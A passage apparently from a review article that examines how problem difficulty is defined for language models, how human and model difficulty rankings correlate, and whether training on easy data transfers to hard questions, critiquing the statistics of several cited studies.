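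In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested whether problem difficulty matters for this method. They had the teacher attempt each problem in a mathematics dataset four times, then trained students on 25,000 problems that the teacher always solved, 25,000 that it never solved, or 25,000 chosen at random. For every pair of teacher and student, the three training sets led to nearly identical accuracy. Training on grade-school problems from GSM8K, or on the hardest part of another dataset, still gave over 80% of the usual gain.

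Selecting problems by the student's own pass rate made little difference either. Using only problems the student always failed, or only those it always solved, changed average accuracy over six tests by at most 0.3 points. Dropping just the problems the student had already mastered added 0.4 to 0.6 points. Li and colleagues call this gain small but consistent. Across two teacher-student pairs and six tests, accuracy fell only once.

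The choice of teacher mattered more. A 7-billion-parameter teacher derived from the same base model as the student produced a much better student than a more accurate 14-billion-parameter teacher from a different base model. Li and colleagues conclude that distillation passes on a way of reasoning rather than answers to particular problems. This would explain why problems the teacher cannot solve are still useful, since a teacher can identify a sensible next step even when it cannot complete the solution.

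### Hardness changes during training

A problem's pass rate can change as the model trains. Suppose a model solves three problems with probabilities of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 before training, and 0.50, 0.95 and 1.00 halfway through. The variances of the pass/fail outcomes go from about 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05 to about 0.25, 0.05 and 0. Selecting problems by variance before training would favor the second problem, but by the halfway point the first is the most informative.

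Problems tend to move from unsolved to partly solved to solved during training, so a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 is entering the informative range and one with 0.9 is leaving it. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* therefore uses uneven limits that keep more problems with low pass rates than with high ones. It also measures pass rates again during training, using only a few attempts per problem because attempting the full set at every step would take too much compute.

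Some text becomes harder for a model during training, like the 12% of tokens in *Rho-1* whose loss rose. Hardness also depends on the training setup. When Vassef and colleagues trained a model on two tasks at once instead of one, some examples that the model had learned late or not at all became easier to learn.

Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, reviewed 107 methods that order training data by difficulty. They separate *global* scores, which are computed once and kept, from *local* scores, which depend on the model's current state. The scores in a data map are global once its training run has finished, and the pass rates in Pikus and colleagues' experiment are also global. In the methods reviewed, scores that use both a model and the task's answers, such as the loss, are mostly local.

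Updating the scores keeps them current but makes results harder to explain. If the problems in a training batch have a lower average pass rate than the previous week's, the selection method may have chosen harder problems, or the model may have got worse at the same ones. Toborek and colleagues call this an attribution problem. A global score, which isn't updated, avoids it but describes an earlier version of the model.

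## Do people and models find the same questions hard?

People and models only partly agree on which questions are hard. When researchers rank questions by how often language models get them wrong, the order usually matches a human ranking of difficulty better than chance would predict, but not closely. Most studies report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if people find four questions progressively harder, but models find the first easiest, then the fourth, the second and the third, the rank correlation is 0.4. Many studies find less agreement than that.

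Studies also define "human difficulty" in different ways. Some use a proxy, such as a question's school grade or length, while others use the human pass rate, the share of real test-takers who answered correctly. A separate group of studies asks a model to predict how hard people will find a question. A model may do this well or badly regardless of which questions it gets wrong itself.

### School grades, steps and answer lengths

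Kordi and colleagues compared several proxies with IRT difficulty, which they estimated from the right and wrong answers of thousands of models. The table includes the two highest correlations they found. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MuSR contains reasoning problems set in stories, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GPQA-Extended contains graduate-level science questions.

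| Dataset | Proxy | Rank correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR | Answer length | −0.13 |
| IFEval | Answer length | −0.14 |
| GPQA-Extended | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 |

The same proxy for difficulty can work on one dataset and fail on another. GSM8K problems all use simple arithmetic, so the number of steps is one of the few ways they differ. A MATH problem with a short solution may depend on an unusual idea, which could be why counting steps does not work there. Results for answer length are also mixed. In MATH, a longer answer leaves more room for mistakes. MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, and if the correct option tends to be the most detailed one, its length could help a model find it.

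On ARC, all the proxies, including school grade and expert ratings, correlated weakly but positively with IRT difficulty. At each grade level, questions were spread roughly evenly from the easiest for models to the hardest. Clark and colleagues found much the same in 2018 with two simple search programs.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task difficult for language models differs from what people consider hard. That may be true, but these correlations are weak evidence for it, because nobody measured whether people found the questions hard. Hase and colleagues also found low correlations among their own proxies for human difficulty, and Kordi and colleagues report that such proxies do not correlate consistently with one another.

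If two equally noisy proxies for human difficulty have independent errors and correlate at 0.2 with each other, each correlates at only about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with human difficulty itself. Even a model that found exactly the same questions hard as people do would therefore correlate at only about 0.45 with either proxy.

### Contest ratings

Ratings of competition problems should be a better measure, since the people who assign them try to judge difficulty directly. In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 language models answer 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset. DeepMath rates its problems on the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) scale, a standard for the difficulty of competition mathematics. They grouped the problems by rating and calculated the models' average accuracy at each level. The rank correlation between level and accuracy was −0.52, so models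 tended to be less accurate on problems with higher ratings.

This is a moderate correlation, but it rests on very few data points. Li, Xu and colleagues also give Kendall's coefficient, another measure of how well two orderings agree, as −0.51. The exact values of the two coefficients match those for ten levels with 34 of the 45 possible pairs in the expected order. With ten points, a rank correlation this large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

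Comparing individual problems is more reliable because it uses all 2,000. The rank correlation between rating and IRT difficulty was 0.34. Kendall's coefficient was 0.25, so for two problems with different ratings, the models find the higher-rated one harder about 62% of the time. If both measures followed bell curves, just under half of the hardest third for people would also be in the hardest third for models, compared with one third by chance.

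The choice of statistical method made little difference, as plain error rates also had a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings. The choice of models mattered more, as using only the 11 Qwen models lowered the correlation to 0.28.

It is also unclear how many of these ratings came from people. Li, Xu and colleagues note that researchers have begun to use language models to assign AoPS ratings automatically. If a model assigned some of DeepMath's ratings, the correlation of 0.34 partly compares one model's difficulty estimates with other models' errors.

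### Four kinds of difficulty signal

In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026) sort difficulty measures by whether they come from people or from a model, and by whether they depend on the task. A sentence can be hard to read but easy to classify, so a measure that ignores the task may miss what makes an example difficult.

| | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
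| Ignores the task | Sentence length, word rarity, readability, sentence structure, the age at which people learn the words | Perplexity for a pretrained model |
| Depends on the task | Disagreement among annotators | Confidence, variability, correctness, loss |

They calculated these measures for 3,647 SNLI pairs. For the task-dependent model measures, they fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with ten random seeds each and recorded predictions at twelve points during training. They measured disagreement by annotation entropy, which is zero when all annotators choose the same label and grows as their choices spread out. A pair with a four-to-one vote has an entropy of 0.50, and the umbrella pair, with three votes for neutral and one for each of the other labels, has 0.95.

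The task-independent measures had almost no correlation with the task-dependent ones. Toborek and colleagues tried to predict each task-dependent measure from all the linguistic features and perplexity together, using both linear and tree-based models. These models explained less than 5% of the variance in annotation entropy and less than 10% of the variance in any measure of training dynamics. Easy-to-learn and ambiguous pairs also had almost the same distributions of length, word rarity and the other features.

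Annotation entropy, in contrast, aligned with the models' confidence, correctness and average loss. Swayamdipta and colleagues similarly found that low-confidence pairs often had low annotator agreement. This overlap between people and models may be narrower than shared difficulty, since a disputed gold label can lower a model's confidence whether or not the pair is hard. Entropy would also count an example as easy if two people agreed on the answer, even if both took a long time to find it.

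The weak results for linguistic features may not hold for other datasets. SNLI's photo captions are mostly short and plain, so their reading difficulty varies little. Readability might matter more for legal contracts or exam passages. The results are still a problem for methods that order training data by sentence length or word rarity on the assumption that models learn shorter, plainer sentences more easily. Toborek and colleagues suggest that when such methods do help, it is probably because the schedule for introducing examples changes the mix of data the model sees.

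### Exam questions with human pass rates

Exam boards try out questions on real students before using them, so they know how hard people found each one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used this information for four sets of questions:

- 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), each answered by more than 300 medical students.
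- 793 English reading questions from Cambridge exams, with difficulty estimated by IRT from test-takers' answers.
- 1,338 reading and writing questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, labelled easy, medium or hard.
- 1,385 SAT mathematics questions with the same three labels.

Twenty-one language models answered every question, and a Rasch model fitted to their answers estimated how difficult each question was for them. The rank correlation with human difficulty was 0.13 on the medical exam, 0.39 on SAT mathematics and about 0.3 on the other two sets. Models and people therefore partly agree on which questions are harder in three of the four sets, but barely agree on the medical exam.

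The medical questions were too easy for the models, which partly explains the result. For 75.6% of the questions, at least 90% of the 21 models answered correctly, meaning 19, 20 or all 21 of them. Rasch difficulty here depends only on the number of correct answers, so these roughly 500 questions fall into only three levels, and a ranking with so many ties cannot follow a human one closely.

Too many easy questions cannot fully explain it, though. Of the third of the medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by at least 90% of the models, compared with about 78% of the other two thirds. How hard students found a question therefore barely affected whether nearly all the models solved it. The gap was much larger on SAT mathematics, at 32.2% for the hardest third and about 66% for the rest.

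The differences come mostly from questions that students find hard and models do not. Li, Chen and colleagues looked for the reverse, questions in the easiest third for people that fewer than half the models answered correctly. They found none in the medical exam and at most 1.3% in any set. Questions like the one about the letters in "independence" hardly appear in these exams.

Other experiments have found similar or stronger agreement. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Park and colleagues (2024) estimated difficulty from the answers of 65 language models and found a correlation of 0.35 with difficulty estimated by IRT calibration. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Liu, Bhandari and Pardos in which answers from diverse groups of models gave difficulty estimates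 that correlated highly with human ones. Mixing weak and strong models helps because few questions are then too easy or too hard for all of them.

Researchers can also choose models that agree more closely with people. According to Kordi and colleagues, *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding et al., 2024) searched for the set of models whose difficulty ranking best matched human judgments. This is a sensible way to build a substitute for human ratings, but a match found by selecting models for their agreement with people doesn't show how well models agree with people in general.

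### Predicting how hard people will find a question

Li, Chen and colleagues also asked the 21 models to predict each question's difficulty. The models saw the question and its correct answer, so they did not have to solve it. The table gives the rank correlation with human difficulty for these predictions and for the difficulty estimated from the models' own errors.

| Exam | Models' errors | Predictions, average of 21 models | GPT-4.1's predictions | GPT-5's predictions |
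|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Cambridge reading | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.1 but predicts human difficulty less well, with an average correlation of 0.34 against 0.44. Most of the gap comes from SAT mathematics. The strong models' predictions fall in a narrow range near the easy end, so they overestimate students. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that finds a question easy cannot tell where a student would struggle.

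They also say that the models' errors match human difficulty even less well than the models' predictions do. This is true for the best models' predictions, but the average model's predictions correlate with human difficulty about as strongly as the errors do on all four exams.

Telling GPT-5 to act as a weak student barely changed its accuracy on SAT reading and writing questions, which was 97.6% under normal instructions and 97.8% in the role. Its difficulty predictions improved, from an average correlation of 0.34 to 0.47, when Li, Chen and colleagues averaged the ones it made without a role and as a weak, average and strong student. They attribute the gain to averaging out noise, because no single role helped reliably.

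The models' predictions agreed more with one another than with human difficulty, especially among the more capable models. Li, Chen and colleagues call this a machine consensus. It suggests that the errors are not just random, since random errors would differ from model to model. Combining many models therefore helps only to a point. On SAT mathematics, adding models one at a time, starting with the best, raised the correlation with human difficulty from 0.56 to 0.66 with 14 models, but adding weaker models after that lowered it.

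The models' predictions of difficulty were nearly unrelated to their own errors, so this consensus is not evidence that models find the same questions hard to answer. In pairs of questions where GPT-5 got one wrong and one right, it had rated the one it got wrong as harder 67% of the time. The average for all the models was 56%, where guessing gives 50%.

Li, Chen and colleagues see this as a lack of self-knowledge. But the models were given the correct answer and asked to rate each question's difficulty on the exam's scale, so there was little reason for their ratings to reflect whether they would have failed it. A model could predict perfectly how hard students find each question and still score near 50% on this test, if it and the students get different questions wrong.

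Results from Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the ENEM, were no better. Brant and colleagues asked ten models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from 1 to 10, trying up to eight prompts per model. They compared the ratings with the questions' official difficulty, which is based on students' answers. With each model's best prompt, the rank correlations ranged from 0.10 for a small Llama model to 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best prompts using the same questions they report results on.

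Again, every model underestimated the difficulty. OpenAI's o3 rated questions about three points too low on average, and GPT-4o about 1.8 points. Brant and colleagues could correct this by adding a constant to a model's ratings, but that doesn't change the order of the questions. They also show that a small error on the rating scale can be misleading, because giving every question the average rating produced a smaller typical error than any of the models, even though it can't distinguish harder questions from easier ones.

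Wang and colleagues compared prompted models with models trained on human difficulty labels, using 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test, each labelled easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and treats confusing easy with hard as four times as bad as a mistake of one level. ConvBERT, a small model they trained on 1,010 labelled questions, scored 0.625 on a test set of 217. GPT-4.1, the best of the prompted models, scored 0.578. That difference is small for a test set of this size, so the much smaller model did about as well as GPT-4.1 once it had examples of what students find hard.

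GPT-5.4, the newest model in the comparison, did worse than GPT-4.1 and tended to underestimate difficulty, as GPT-5 did in the earlier experiment. The two studies are not independent, however. They share three researchers and probably the same SAT questions, since both used 1,338 questions after removing those with figures.

### Why the two orders differ

One likely reason is the text that models see in pretraining. A medical student may miss a question about a rare disease, whereas a language model may have seen that disease described many times. This fits the low correlation on the medical exam, which mostly tests knowledge, and the higher one on SAT mathematics, which requires working out a new answer. Even Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered 71% of the medical questions correctly, compared with 40% of the Cambridge reading questions and 23% of the SAT mathematics questions.

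Some models may also have seen the exam questions themselves, which would make those questions look easier than they are. But we can't predict from exposure alone whether human and model difficulty will correlate positively or negatively, since students also study past papers and learn common topics better than rare ones.

Changing how a question is written can also make it harder for models, though perhaps not for people. Li, Xu and colleagues trained a model to rewrite mathematics problems so that other models would find them harder. In one problem, a table-tennis tournament has twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones, and the solver must find the number of games. The rewritten version asks the same thing but labels the two groups R and L. Qwen2.5-72B solved the original and failed the rewritten version.

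They then collected rewritten problems that needed no deeper reasoning than the originals and compared model accuracy on the two versions. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.6% on easy problems, from 68.6% to 55.7% on medium ones and from 62.5% to 43.8% on hard ones. They assume the rewritten problems are no harder for people, but they did not test any people. Some of these "surface" changes added irrelevant information or replaced the numbers, which could easily make a problem harder for students too.

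People and models sometimes receive different versions of a question. Brant and colleagues translated the ENEM questions into English and replaced figures with text descriptions, leaving in minor transcription errors. Students found the mathematics questions with figures easier than those without, but the models rated the two groups about equally hard. A student can quickly read a value off a graph, while a model given only a description may have to reconstruct the graph first.

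Coarse labels are a less convincing explanation. If a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, a perfect ranking still has a rank correlation of about 0.94 with those three labels. Coarseness therefore lowers it by far too little to explain a correlation of 0.39 on SAT mathematics.

Noise in the difficulty labels could matter more. If models and people truly correlated at 0.5, and a human rating correlated at 0.7 with how hard people find a question, the observed correlation would be about 0.35. This might explain part of the weak agreement with expert ratings and contest levels. It cannot explain why the medical exam has the lowest correlation of the four. More than 300 students answered each question on that exam, so a pass rate of 70% has a standard error of under 3 percentage points.

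The model pass rates are noisier than the human ones. If 70% of 21 models answer a question correctly, that pass rate has a standard error of about 10 points, even if the models' errors are independent. Kordi and colleagues avoid this problem by using thousands of models, but they have no human pass rates for comparison.

Some proxies measure neither people's difficulty nor models'. Answer length is the clearest case, because its correlation with IRT difficulty ranges from 0.56 on one dataset to −0.28 on another. Question length can also mislead, since a short question may be a riddle and a long one may contain most of its own answer. Results that use length or word rarity as "human difficulty" mostly show that these features are poor measures of hardness. Correlations with human pass rates are better evidence of a real difference between people and models, though they are also consistent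 with models and students finding many of the same questions hard, particularly in mathematics.

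## Is easy training data enough for hard questions under each definition?

People and models only partly agree on which questions are hard, so the two definitions can select different easy training data. Hase and colleagues, who relied mostly on human labels, found in 2024 that models trained on easy examples did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard examples. Kordi and colleagues, who relied only on model-defined difficulty, found in 2025 that training on easy questions did little to improve models on hard ones and sometimes made them worse. The definition of "easy" may explain part of this disagreement, but differences in the models, the amount of training data and the measures of success probably explain much of it.

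### How much of the gap easy data closes

Hase and colleagues test three versions of a model on the same hard questions. One gets no examples (they call it unsupervised), one gets easy examples and one gets hard examples. Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) is the share of the gain from hard examples that easy examples also deliver:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

Suppose the unsupervised model gets 50% of the hard questions right, the model with easy examples gets 58% and the model with hard examples gets 60%. Easy examples add 8 points and hard examples add 10, so the SGR is 80%. An SGR of 100% means that easy examples are as good as hard ones, and 0% means that they are no better than none. Values above 100% or below 0% are also possible.

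Because SGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how much the examples helped. Accuracies of 50.0%, 50.8% and 51.0% also give an SGR of 80%, although the examples barely helped. A small gap also makes the ratio unreliable. On 600 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so if the measured gap is 1 point, the true gap could easily be zero.

### Results with human difficulty labels

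Hase and colleagues mainly used Llama-2-70b, a 70-billion-parameter base model from 2023, so their results describe that generation of models. They supplied the examples in three ways. The first was in-context learning, which puts examples in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They used ten examples for ARC and MMLU and eight for GSM8K and StrategyQA. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations and fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, both with 160 examples. There were too few hard questions to use more. Their part of MMLU, which covers five science and mathematics subjects, has only 603 college-level questions for both the hard training examples and the hard test.

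Most of the cut-offs between easy and hard were chosen by hand. In ARC, grades 3 to 5 were easy and grade 8 was hard. In MMLU, high school questions were easy and college ones hard. GSM8K problems with two or three steps were easy, and those with six or more were hard. The table gives the SGR for in-context learning, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Human difficulty label | SGR on hard questions (%) | SGR on all questions (%) |
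|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96 ± 10 | 100 ± 9 |
| ARC | Expert rating from 1 to 3 | 98 ± 36 | 96 ± 8 |
| ARC | Type of thinking required | 100 ± 20 | 98 ± 8 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97 ± 59 | 100 ± 27 |
| StrategyQA | Number of reasoning steps | 72 ± 93 | 87 ± 32 |
| GSM8K | Number of reasoning steps | 79 ± 60 | 98 ± 39 |

Hase and colleagues summarise the hard-question results as an SGR of 70% to 100%, which describes the estimates, but the intervals are much wider. Only two of the six intervals, for school grade and type of thinking on ARC, exclude an SGR below 70%. The MMLU interval runs from 38% to 156%, and the StrategyQA interval includes zero. They call the results statistically significant, but the p-value is 0.08 for MMLU and StrategyQA, and the test is only for a difference from zero.

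The intervals are wide because calculating them involves dividing by a small gap in accuracy. For example, ten randomly chosen examples raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy on the whole MMLU selection from 48.3% to 56.8%, and dividing by that 8.5-point gap multiplies the sampling error roughly twelvefold. The intervals are narrower when the test covers all questions, but that includes the easy ones, so those results don't show how much easy examples help on hard questions.

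ARC therefore provides the strongest evidence, but it is also the easiest of the four datasets. Its questions are for pupils in grades 3 to 8, and Llama-2-70b answered 86% of them correctly without any examples.

On GSM8K, Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of the problems when told to think step by step and 56.2% when given eight worked examples. Some of this gain may come from seeing how to lay out a solution and state the answer, which a two-step problem shows as well as an eight-step one. If the format accounts for most of the gain, the SGR will be high even if the easy examples teach little about solving hard problems.

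Hase and colleagues tested this explanation on MMLU and StrategyQA, but not on GSM8K. They prompted models with trivial questions in the right format, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny. Accuracy on hard questions still varied with the difficulty of the prompt examples, and in three of four comparisons the best prompt was significantly better than the others. So something besides the format matters, but the test doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from the format. The results also suggest that examples can be too easy.

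Easy data helped less when the difficulty gap was wider. On college-level science and mathematics questions, the SGR for in-context learning was 97% with high school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples. Even 57% is a large share, given how far third-grade science is from college physics.

Their explanation is that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. This is plausible, since ten examples can hardly teach college chemistry. If so, the result depends on what the model learned in pretraining. They found an SGR near 100% on MMLU for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the effect did not require the largest model.

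Easy data can even be the better choice when hard data costs more or has more wrong labels. Hase and colleagues trained classifiers on 10 to 320 examples and assumed that a hard example costs twice as much to label. For the same labelling budget, easy examples gave better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. On MMLU, easy data was also better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. These conditions are realistic because experts make many mistakes on specialised questions.

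### The same experiment with a model-defined split

Hase and colleagues also ran the experiment with the MDL score, the only difficulty measure in their study that comes from models. They used scores from four smaller models to sort questions for Llama-2-70b, counting the 30% with the highest scores as easy and the 30% with the lowest as hard.

Hase and colleagues report that the SGR stayed high with this split too. They present the result as a chart, without an interval like those they give for the six human-label results above. The experiment used only in-context learning and left out GSM8K because generating long solutions would have taken too much computation.

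Still, it is useful evidence about the disagreement with Kordi and colleagues. When a model-based definition of "easy" replaced the human ones, with the same model and method, easy examples still worked well. This suggests that using models to define difficulty does not by itself make easy data fail.

Wrong labels could have inflated the result, though. Questions with wrong gold labels collect in the low-probability group, so some of the ten hard prompt examples may have had wrong answers. If this lowered the accuracy with hard examples from 60% to 58% in the worked example above, the SGR would rise from 80% to 100%, even though the easy examples were no more useful.

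### Training on one difficulty bin at a time

Kordi and colleagues divided the data more finely, sorting each dataset into ten equal bins by IRT difficulty. They fine-tuned a model on a single bin for five epochs, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for every bin. They used seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

The change in accuracy for each pair of training and test bins is relative to the same model before fine-tuning. Gains were largest when the two bins were close in difficulty and shrank as the gap widened. At wide gaps, fine-tuning often reduced accuracy below the zero-shot level, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy.

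On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin helped with neighbouring bins, but the benefit disappeared quickly starting around the middle of the difficulty scale. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy questions. On ARC, the choice of training bin made almost no difference. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well between bins, but the Llama models did not.

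Most of the bins in the table are small. The last column is the standard error of an accuracy of 50% measured on one bin.

| Dataset | Questions | Questions per bin | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | about 1,203 | 1.4 |
| BBH | 5,250 | 525 | 2.2 |
| MATH | 1,324 | about 132 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | about 132 | 4.3 |
| ARC | 1,170 | 117 | 4.6 |
| MuSR | 756 | about 76 | 5.7 |

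With batches of eight, five epochs on an ARC bin come to about 73 updates, at a low learning rate. This makes it hard to tell whether the knowledge did not transfer between difficulty levels or the model learned little. Kordi and colleagues report that training accuracy averaged 84%, so the models fit their training data fairly well. But they tried two smaller datasets with fewer than 55 questions per bin, found no meaningful sign of learning, and left them out of the main results. ARC has only about twice as many questions per bin, so it may have had a milder form of the same problem.

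Each experiment also used a single random seed, so the variation in each cell between runs is unknown. The evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any one cell, because the pattern appears in many cells and several models. MMLU-Pro has the largest bins and shows the pattern clearly.

Some of the pattern may come from the kind of question rather than its difficulty. BBH combines many different tasks, and one question in its easiest bin asks for the value of a short Boolean expression. If some tasks are mostly easy and others mostly hard, training on one end of the scale and testing on the other also means switching tasks. The same could happen with the subjects in MMLU-Pro.

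Transfer can fail for such reasons even when difficulty doesn't change. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) trained models on planning problems written as graphs or code and tested them on the same kind of problem in ordinary language. The solution method was the same, but the training did not reliably carry over.

On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions made every model worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions written by a Qwen or Llama model. Presumably some problems, mostly in the hardest bins, had no correct model-written solution. If these kept their original solutions, the hard bins had more of the training text that made models worse, which complicates the results. The evaluation also cut answers off at 256 tokens, which is short for a competition problem.

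An SGR cannbe calculated from these results because they don't include how much training on the hardest questions improves accuracy on other equally hard questions. Kordi and colleagues left out the cases where the training and test bins were the same, since a model would then be tested on its own training questions. The closest substitute is training on a neighbouring hard bin, and training on harder examples often did improve accuracy on hard ones. Where this happened and easy training had no effect, the SGR would be close to zero.

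Kordi and colleagues also measure whether easy training improves on the untrained model, while Hase and colleagues compare that improvement with the one from hard training. If easy training gained 1 point and hard training gained 2, the result would count as nearly no transfer in the first study and as an SGR of 50% in the second. The starting model matters too, because an instruction-tuned model can already answer in the expected format and so has less to gain from examples than a base model such as Llama-2-70b.

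### Chess ratings and contest results

Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer partly because human difficulty labels do not match what is hard for models. If so, studies with good human labels should show better transfer, but two studies that used records of human performance did not.

The first is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which is mainly about training strong models on the answers of weaker ones. One experiment in its appendix used chess puzzles from the website Lichess, where a puzzle's Elo rating goes up when players fail it and down when they solve it. Models of several sizes, up to GPT-4, trained on the correct first move of up to 50,000 easy puzzles. The maximum rating for an "easy" puzzle varied from 800 to 1,300.

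Training on easy puzzles improved accuracy on the whole test set, but on puzzles rated 2,000 or more, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones or slightly worse. The benefit usually extended to ratings of about 1,500 and sometimes higher. Kordi and colleagues found something similar, although the difficulty ratings here came from people. These ratings are imperfect because they apply to a whole sequence of moves, while the models only had to find the first.

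Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, compared human and model-defined difficulty more directly. They collected six datasets with a numerical difficulty rating for every problem. For mathematics contests they used the percentage of students who solved each problem, and for programming and chess they used records of people's attempts on public websites. For GSM8K, ARC and WinoGrande they estimated IRT difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models.

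They then divided the training problems into seven difficulty bins, trained a model on each bin, and compared each model with one trained on the same number of problems of mixed difficulty. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mathematics contests and GSM8K. For the chess puzzles, they used a small GPT-2 model already trained on chess games. On all three datasets, training helped most when the training and test problems were similarly difficult, whether the difficulty ratings came from humans, as for the contests and chess, or from models, as for GSM8K.

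The tendency to transfer best between similar difficulties is therefore not limited to model-defined hardness. The size of the effect varied more by model and task. In chess, the benefit of training extended to more distant difficulty levels. On the contests and GSM8K, training on harder problems generalized much worse than training on a mixture.

GSM8K is a poor dataset for comparing the definitions, because human judgments and IRT difficulties seem to rank its problems in nearly the same order. Ding and colleagues showed pairs of problems to 50 participants and compared the majority view of five people on which was harder with the IRT difficulties. The two agreed on 94% of the GSM8K pairs, 74% of the ARC pairs and 73% of the WinoGrande pairs. Many participants said that they could not easily rank the ARC and WinoGrande questions. These figures depend on how far apart in difficulty the problems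 in each pair were, so they are not a general measure of agreement.

The appendix of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also tested two other definitions of difficulty on language tasks. One measured a question's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that consistently answered it correctly after training on other questions. With the number of training examples held constant and all labels correct, accuracy usually rose as the training set included more difficult questions, but small models did worse once the questions were too hard for them to fit. Large models trained only on easy questions often still performed well.

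For the other definition, GPT-4 repeatedly judged which of two questions was easier, and these judgments were turned into a rating for each question. Training on the easiest 30% or 50% by this rating gave very good results on harder questions, but the paper notes that noisy ratings may explain this. If the ratings are partly random, the "easy" set contains many hard questions, and training on it resembles training on everything. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for small models.

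According to Kordi and colleagues, two other studies from 2024 used human difficulty labels and reached different conclusions. Sun and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on easy data do not necessarily do well on harder data, but reward models, which score answers instead of writing them, can. Zhe Yang and colleagues found that training on hard data made a model more consistent on similar, easier questions than training on easy data did. So studies that define difficulty the same way disagree about as much as studies that define it differently.

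### Newer experiments on difficulty and transfer

*Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes models separately on the easy, medium and hard thirds of datasets. Its results suggest that the best difficulty depends on the model's ability and the amount of data. According to the paper, a model trained on data that is too easy does not extend what it learned to harder test problems, while a model trained on data that is too hard does not generalize well even to new problems of the same difficulty. More data reduces both problems, so the best difficulty changes with the size of the training set.

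Training on hard problems can even hurt small models. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) trains small models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on MATH problems, which have human difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Training on levels 1 to 3 worked about as well as training on all five. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on level 4 problems when trained only on levels 1 to 3 (29.0% against 12.5%). The restricted set was also smaller, but the model trained on it still did better on level 4 than a control trained on an equally small random sample from all levels.

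Under a human definition of difficulty, easy data was clearly more than enough here. Level 5 competition problems are probably too hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always fails. That would explain why this result looks opposite to that of Pikus and colleagues, whose models gained most from the hardest problems.

Problem difficulty mattered little in Li and colleagues' on-policy distillation experiments, but variety seemed to help. Student models trained only on grade-school problems or only on very hard ones generally did worse than those trained on a more varied mixture. The mixture came from a different dataset, so its advantage may not be due to difficulty alone.

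*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles text and images, on a hard subset of ImageNet raised accuracy on ImageNet by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 points on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects in other styles, such as drawings. Medium-difficulty data improved in-distribution accuracy and kept out-of-distribution accuracy about level or slightly higher. Easy data also kept out-of-distribution accuracy stable but improved in-distribution accuracy less than medium data did. ImageNet-R tests unfamiliar styles rather than harder questions, so this result is more relevant to robustness than to easy-to-hard generalization.

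### Why easy data did worst in the 2020 data-map experiments

Swayamdipta and colleagues seem to contradict Hase and colleagues even more directly, since they found that training on the easy-to-learn third of WinoGrande produced a worse model than training on a random third. Part of the contradiction disappears when both results are compared on the same measure.

Swayamdipta and colleagues do not report an untrained baseline, but guessing between two options gives about 50%. Training on the easy-to-learn third of the data gave 69.4% accuracy on WinoGrande's validation questions, and training on the hard-to-learn third gave 77.9%. Those are gains of 19.4 and 27.9 points over guessing, and dividing the first by the second gives an SGR of 70%. The same calculation gives 91% on the WSC puzzles. Hase and colleagues call SGRs in this range surprisingly good.

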